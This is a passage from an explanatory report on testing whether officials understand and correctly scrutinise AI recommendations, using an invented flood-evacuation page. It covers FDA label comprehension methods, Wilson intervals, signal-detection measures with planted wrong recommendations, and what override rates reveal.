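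Readers have more trouble when they must combine figures. In *Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions*, Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experts in reviewing evidence, 40 clinicians and 40 members of the public about four tables. About nine in ten answered correctly when a simple table held the answer in a single cell. On the hardest table, 34% got one question wrong. The experts did no better overall than the clinicians.

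The study probably exaggerated the difficulty, because the software showed only one cell at a time and participants had to remember the rest. But an official reading the flood page also has to combine figures, and might correctly repeat that the second model gives 12% without noticing that this is below 20% and would favour waiting.

Evidence to Decision frameworks, a more ambitious format from the same tradition, take a panel through up to 12 criteria, including benefits, harms, cost and fairness, with the evidence on each beside the panel's judgement. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* (Rosenbaum, Moberg and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of building and revising the frameworks with users. The team included a criterion only if they could find a decision that it had changed.

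Panel chairs said the frameworks kept discussions on track. But one organisation reported that some panels felt they were only approving boxes that staff had already ticked, so the developers added a space to record the panel's discussion. Some users also expected the digital version to calculate the conclusion. This feedback helps show how people work with a structured form, but Rosenbaum and colleagues did not measure whether panels understood the evidence better.

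### The American test for medicine labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for measuring whether people understand the labels on nonprescription medicines, which they must use correctly without a doctor to explain them. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) asks companies to decide before a study which messages matter most and what share of people must understand each one. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share who understood it is above that minimum. A study with several main messages would normally need to pass on all of them.

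The FDA used the method for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, after manufacturers said that having to run such studies discouraged them from seeking approval to sell it without a prescription. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* included 710 people, of whom 430 used opioids or knew someone who did. Participants read a draft label, talked through what they would do for a friend who had overdosed, then answered questions about imaginary emergencies.

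| Message | Floor | Understood | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0–97.1% | Passed |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9–99.0% | Passed |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9–92.4% | Missed |
| All three of these steps | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0–83.9% | Missed |
| Repeat the dose if needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8–95.5% | Passed |
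| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8–93.1% | Passed |
| What the drug is for | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9–97.7% | Passed |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6–96.1% | Passed |

Most of the people who failed on the emergency call (44 of 69) would have called 911, but only after waiting to see what happened. Asking only whether to call would have missed this mistake. The combined result for the three steps shows that people can understand each part of a document without putting the parts together. If 90% of officials understood each of six messages on the flood page, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 53% would understand all six.

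The results also depended on who took part and how the researchers scored the answers. Among people with normal reading skills, 94.7% understood the message to call 911, compared with 81.4% of those with weaker skills. When asked what the drug was for, 96.5% gave a correct or acceptable answer, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. Staff who write their scoring rules after reading the answers could easily turn a failure into a pass.

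The FDA accepted the label despite the two missed floors. Its reviewers pointed out that the result for calling 911 was close and the scoring was strict, and they asked companies to look for better wording. This was reasonable for a drug that saves lives, but an agency that sets a floor and then excuses a near miss will find it easier to excuse the next one. FDA staff who had not run the study did review the results, and a flood agency could arrange the same kind of review.

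An average comprehension score can hide the most dangerous misunderstanding. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a pilot study of a contraceptive pill label with 163 people. At least 95% understood 10 of the 11 main messages, but only 89% understood the other one, that people who have had a blood clot should not take the pill. On the flood page, a high score on the time of the next forecast would not make up for a low score on the 20% threshold.

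A label that passes may still not change what people do. The FDA warns that these studies do not predict behaviour, which needs a separate study of people using the product. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* explains that people may use a product correctly less often than they answer questions about it correctly, because correct use often requires them to apply several pieces of information at once. An official could likewise answer every question about the flood page correctly and still do whatever the AI recommends, so staff need to test officials' decisions as well as their understanding.

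### A test for the flood page

Staff could adapt the method in eight steps:

1. Name the messages that could lead to a wrong decision if the official misunderstood them, and set a floor for each.
2. Write questions and scoring rules on recall, meaning and application.
3. Recruit officials who have the power to order evacuations, or who stand in for those who do.
4. Give them the time they would have on the night, which is ten minutes for the page and two for the call.
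5. Interview a few officials as they read, and ask them to think aloud.
6. Fix the worst problems and repeat the interviews with new people.
7. Put the questions to a larger group, and check each message against its floor.
8. Randomly give some officials the package and others a bare recommendation, and compare their decisions.

These six questions use the invented flood page.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
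|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is the latest safe time to start evacuating? | 03:40 |
| Recall | Which instrument is not working? | The upstream river gauge |
| Meaning | Analytic confidence is low. What does that tell you about the chance of a flood? | The estimate has a weak basis, but a flood is not necessarily unlikely |
| Meaning | Suppose tonight's rain forecast is too high. What would that do to the two models' estimates? | Both would probably be too high, because both use that forecast |
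| Application | Suppose the chance of a serious flood were 15%. Would you expect less harm from A or B, and why? | B, because 15% is below 20% |
| Application | Suppose you think a needless evacuation does 4 units of harm. At a 30% chance, is A or B better, and why? | B, because A is better only if that harm is less than about 3.1 |

The last two questions ask officials to explain their answers because an official who guessed would be right half the time. If 80% of officials understood the threshold and the rest guessed between A and B, about 90% would choose the right letter. The FDA recommends following such questions with "Why did you say that?" for the same reason.

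Staff also need to avoid questions that hint at the answer. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a choice, because it sounds responsible and people pick it when they don't know the answer. "Ask the river engineer" would have the same effect here. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer, and no question should reveal the answer to a later one. The fifth question, for example, must come after any question that asks what the threshold is.

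People in the label studies could look at the label as they answered. Officials should also be able to look at the flood page during the test, since they will have it in front of them when they decide. The recall questions then test whether officials can find a fact quickly. After the two-minute call, officials have no page to look at, so the same questions test memory.

The flood test should have a time limit, unlike the naloxone study, whose participants read the label at their own pace even though it was meant for emergencies. Officials could take the test at the end of a shift, or with a colleague interrupting them, because they are likely to read the page under those conditions.

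Who takes part in the test matters just as much. Emergency planning staff are easy to find but may already know what "expected loss" means. Since technical knowledge varied widely among the officials in the Turing Institute exercise, testers should include people who are uncomfortable with statistics and report those participants' results separately.

### What the interviews can find

Interviews with a few readers often reveal problems that the writers had not foreseen. In *Facilitating evidence uptake*, researchers tested a summary with public-health decision-makers in German-speaking countries. All of them liked the summary-of-findings table, but most had trouble understanding it. The researchers moved the key messages to the front page, explained what the results could mean in practice and added a glossary. They also dropped their four-page limit, because several participants preferred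 a longer, better-organized summary. So if officials struggle with the flood page, cutting more words from it may not help.

Examples can help when a definition is unclear. *Decision-Making about Healthcare Related Tests and Diagnostic Strategies* reports that results for several levels of disease in the population confused people who tested tables on the accuracy of medical tests. A new layout and a sample scenario for each level reduced the confusion. For the flood, staff could replace an explanation of the threshold with two short cases, one at 15% and one at 30%.

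A round of interviews needs only a few people to find common problems. If a third of officials would misread a sentence, there is a 91% chance that at least one of six interviewees will misread it. If only one official in ten would misread it, the chance falls to 47%. Six interviews without a problem are therefore weak evidence that the page is safe, and the larger test is still necessary.

If the interviews produce many complaints, staff can rank them as Rosenbaum and colleagues did, starting with problems that stopped people using the framework or caused serious misunderstandings. For example, an official's mistaken belief that option B means doing nothing until 03:40 would rank above a dislike of the font.

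### How many officials to test

Suppose staff set a floor of 80% for the question about the threshold, and 36 of 40 officials answer it correctly. The result is 90%, but a different 40 officials might have done worse. The Wilson interval, which works well for small groups, shows how much worse. If *p* is the share who were correct and *n* the number tested, its two ends are:

(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

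For 36 of 40, this gives (0.948 ± 0.105) ÷ 1.096, or about 77% to 96%. The lower end is below 80%, so the page has not passed.

| Officials tested | Correct | 95% Wilson interval | Passes an 80% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 (90%) | 77–96% | No |
| 40 | 37 (92.5%) | 80.1–97% | Just |
| 80 | 72 (90%) | 81–95% | Yes |

The middle row shows why staff should choose the method in advance. The exact method that the FDA used for naloxone is slightly more cautious and puts the lower end for 37 of 40 at 79.6%, which would fail.

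A good page can fail the test by chance. If 90% of officials would understand the threshold, a test of 40 officials has a 42% chance of passing, and a test of 80 has a 59% chance. The FDA recommends a study large enough to give an adequate label an 80% to 90% chance of passing, which here would take about 110 to 140 officials. Few towns have that many people who can order an evacuation, but authorities that share a form could test it together.

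Staff could also improve the page before the test. If 95% of officials would understand the threshold, the page has an 86% chance of passing a test with 40 officials. But if it has six messages, each understood by 95% of officials, the chance of passing on all six is about 41% if the results are independent. Requiring two or three messages to pass is better than treating everything on the page as essential.

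An agency that can find only a dozen officials should still test the page with them. It can use their mistakes to improve the wording, but it shouldn't report the result as proof that officials understand the page.

### Planting wrong recommendations

The last step compares officials who receive the package with officials who receive only the recommendation, to see whether the package leads to better decisions. Comprehension questions would be an unfair measure here, because an official who received only "A: evacuate now" could not know about the broken gauge. Both groups should also have whatever else they would have on the night, such as the engineer's telephone number.

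Each official could decide on 12 invented flood cases, four of which include a wrong recommendation. A recommendation is wrong if the evidence available at the time doesn't support it, so a recommendation to evacuate isn't wrong just because the river later stays within its banks. For example, the system might recommend A when the chance of a flood is 15%, rely on a gauge that has been stuck for two days, or send people along a closed road. Before the test begins, experts should agree on which recommendations are wrong.

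Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. Officials who reject everything would score 100% on hits, so neither rate means much alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two other measures:

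- sensitivity, *d'* = z(H) − z(F), is how well officials tell wrong recommendations from right ones;
- the criterion, *c* = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)], is how much evidence they need before they reject one.

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(90%) is 1.28. A higher criterion means officials are less inclined to reject. Benk and Miller used the same formulas for their word puzzles, where a hit was a correctly identified theme.

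Here are invented results for a bare recommendation and two versions of the package.

| What officials saw | Hits | False alarms | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| First package | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 |
| Second package | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The first package only made officials more suspicious. They caught 74% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, but they also rejected far more of the right ones, and their sensitivity stayed at about 1.3. A printed warning that AI makes mistakes might have had the same effect. The second package raised sensitivity to about 1.7, so it helped officials tell good advice from bad.

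Even so, the second package could lead to more mistakes than the bare recommendation if the system is usually right, for example in 90 cases out of 100.

| What officials saw | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| First package | 2.6 | 23.4 | 26 |
| Second package | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The problem with the second package is the criterion. If officials kept the same sensitivity but rejected only 10% of right recommendations, they would still catch about 66% of the wrong ones and make about 12 mistakes. Staff could encourage officials to reject fewer recommendations by telling them how often the system is wrong. Whether staff should do so depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, since five accepted errors could be worse than 18 needless rejections.

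The test may also make officials suspicious, because a third of its recommendations are wrong. How readily they reject recommendations (their criterion) could be quite different on an ordinary night, so the test is better evidence of how well they can tell good recommendations from bad ones (their sensitivity).

Sensitivity is hard to measure precisely. With 40 officials in each group and 12 cases per official, the difference of 0.40 between the second package and the bare recommendation would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.78. That calculation treats every answer as independent, but answers from one official tend to be alike, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero. A hit rate of 0% or 100% also has no z value. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total before calculating the rates.

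A low hit rate doesn't always mean that officials failed to notice the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change what a system does. An official might see that the road is closed but think that nobody is allowed to overrule the system. For each case, staff should ask officials whether the recommendation is sound before asking what they would do. If officials answer the first question well and the second badly, they need clearer authority, which redesigning the package won't provide.

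### Checking understanding in live use

A package that passes a test may fail it months later, after officials have seen the same form thirty times. Planted cases can show whether officials still read the package. For example, an office that handles thousands of benefit claims could add a few invented files containing wrong recommendations to the normal work. A second system would stop decisions on these files before they took effect, and staff would later remove the files from the official records.

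A flood agency can test officials by including a faulty recommendation in an exercise each season. Officials would know that this happens, but not which exercise has the fault or what the fault is. Nobody should plant a false flood warning in a live emergency system, because crews might act on it or people might doubt the next real warning.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones. If staff plant only misspelled street names, officials will learn to check spelling. Staff should instead draw the errors from past incidents and near misses, and change them regularly. They also need to plant some cases in which an odd-looking recommendation is right, or they will never see whether officials raise false alarms.

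An official who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 70%, with a Wilson interval of about 48% to 85%. That range is too wide to rank colleagues against one another, and using individual scores for discipline would encourage people to reject anything unusual. An office's pooled results are more reliable and more useful for improving the form.

Written reasons provide information that the rates don't. If officials have to explain only their rejections, accepting becomes the quicker choice, so the form should ask for a sentence in both cases. A reason such as "The chance is above 20% even without the town gauge" shows that the official used the page, while "I agree with the AI" is no evidence of understanding. Staff can read a random sample of these sentences each month and look for reasons that contradict the package or repeat the same wording.

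Outcome reviews then compare decisions with what happened. They work best for groups of decisions, because one outcome proves little. For floods, staff can see whether the river rose, whichever option the official chose. Other decisions are harder to review. An employment service, for example, can see what happened to a jobseeker who received coaching, but not what would have happened without it. Rambjer's Swedish study could overcome this problem only because jobseekers did not choose their caseworker.

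### What a low override rate means

Many agencies already know what share of recommendations their officials reject. This rate is easy to collect, but agencies can learn very little from it alone. Agudo and colleagues report a 3.2% rejection rate for Catalonia's prison risk ratings, which could mean that the system is nearly always right or that officials hardly check it.

| In 1,000 ratings | Good system, attentive officials | Poor system, inattentive officials |
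|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong ratings that officials reject | 28 | 20 |
| Right ratings that officials reject | 4 | 12 |
| Total rejected | 32 (3.2%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Wrong ratings that officials accept | 12 | 180 |

The second system lets through 15 times as many errors as the first, and nobody could tell from the override rate. Planted cases would reveal the difference quickly, because officials using the first system catch 70% of wrong ratings and officials using the second catch 10%.

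A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. The Swedish caseworkers' rate was 13.5%, about four times the Catalan one, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. An agency that set its staff an override target would probably get more overrides, including more rejections of good advice.

Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. If the rate falls from 10% to 3% in the month after a supplier updates the system, the new version may be better. If it falls steadily over a year with no update, officials may have stopped checking the recommendations. In either case, the agency can check a random sample of accepted recommendations as carefully as it checks the rejected ones, because any errors officials missed will be among those they accepted.
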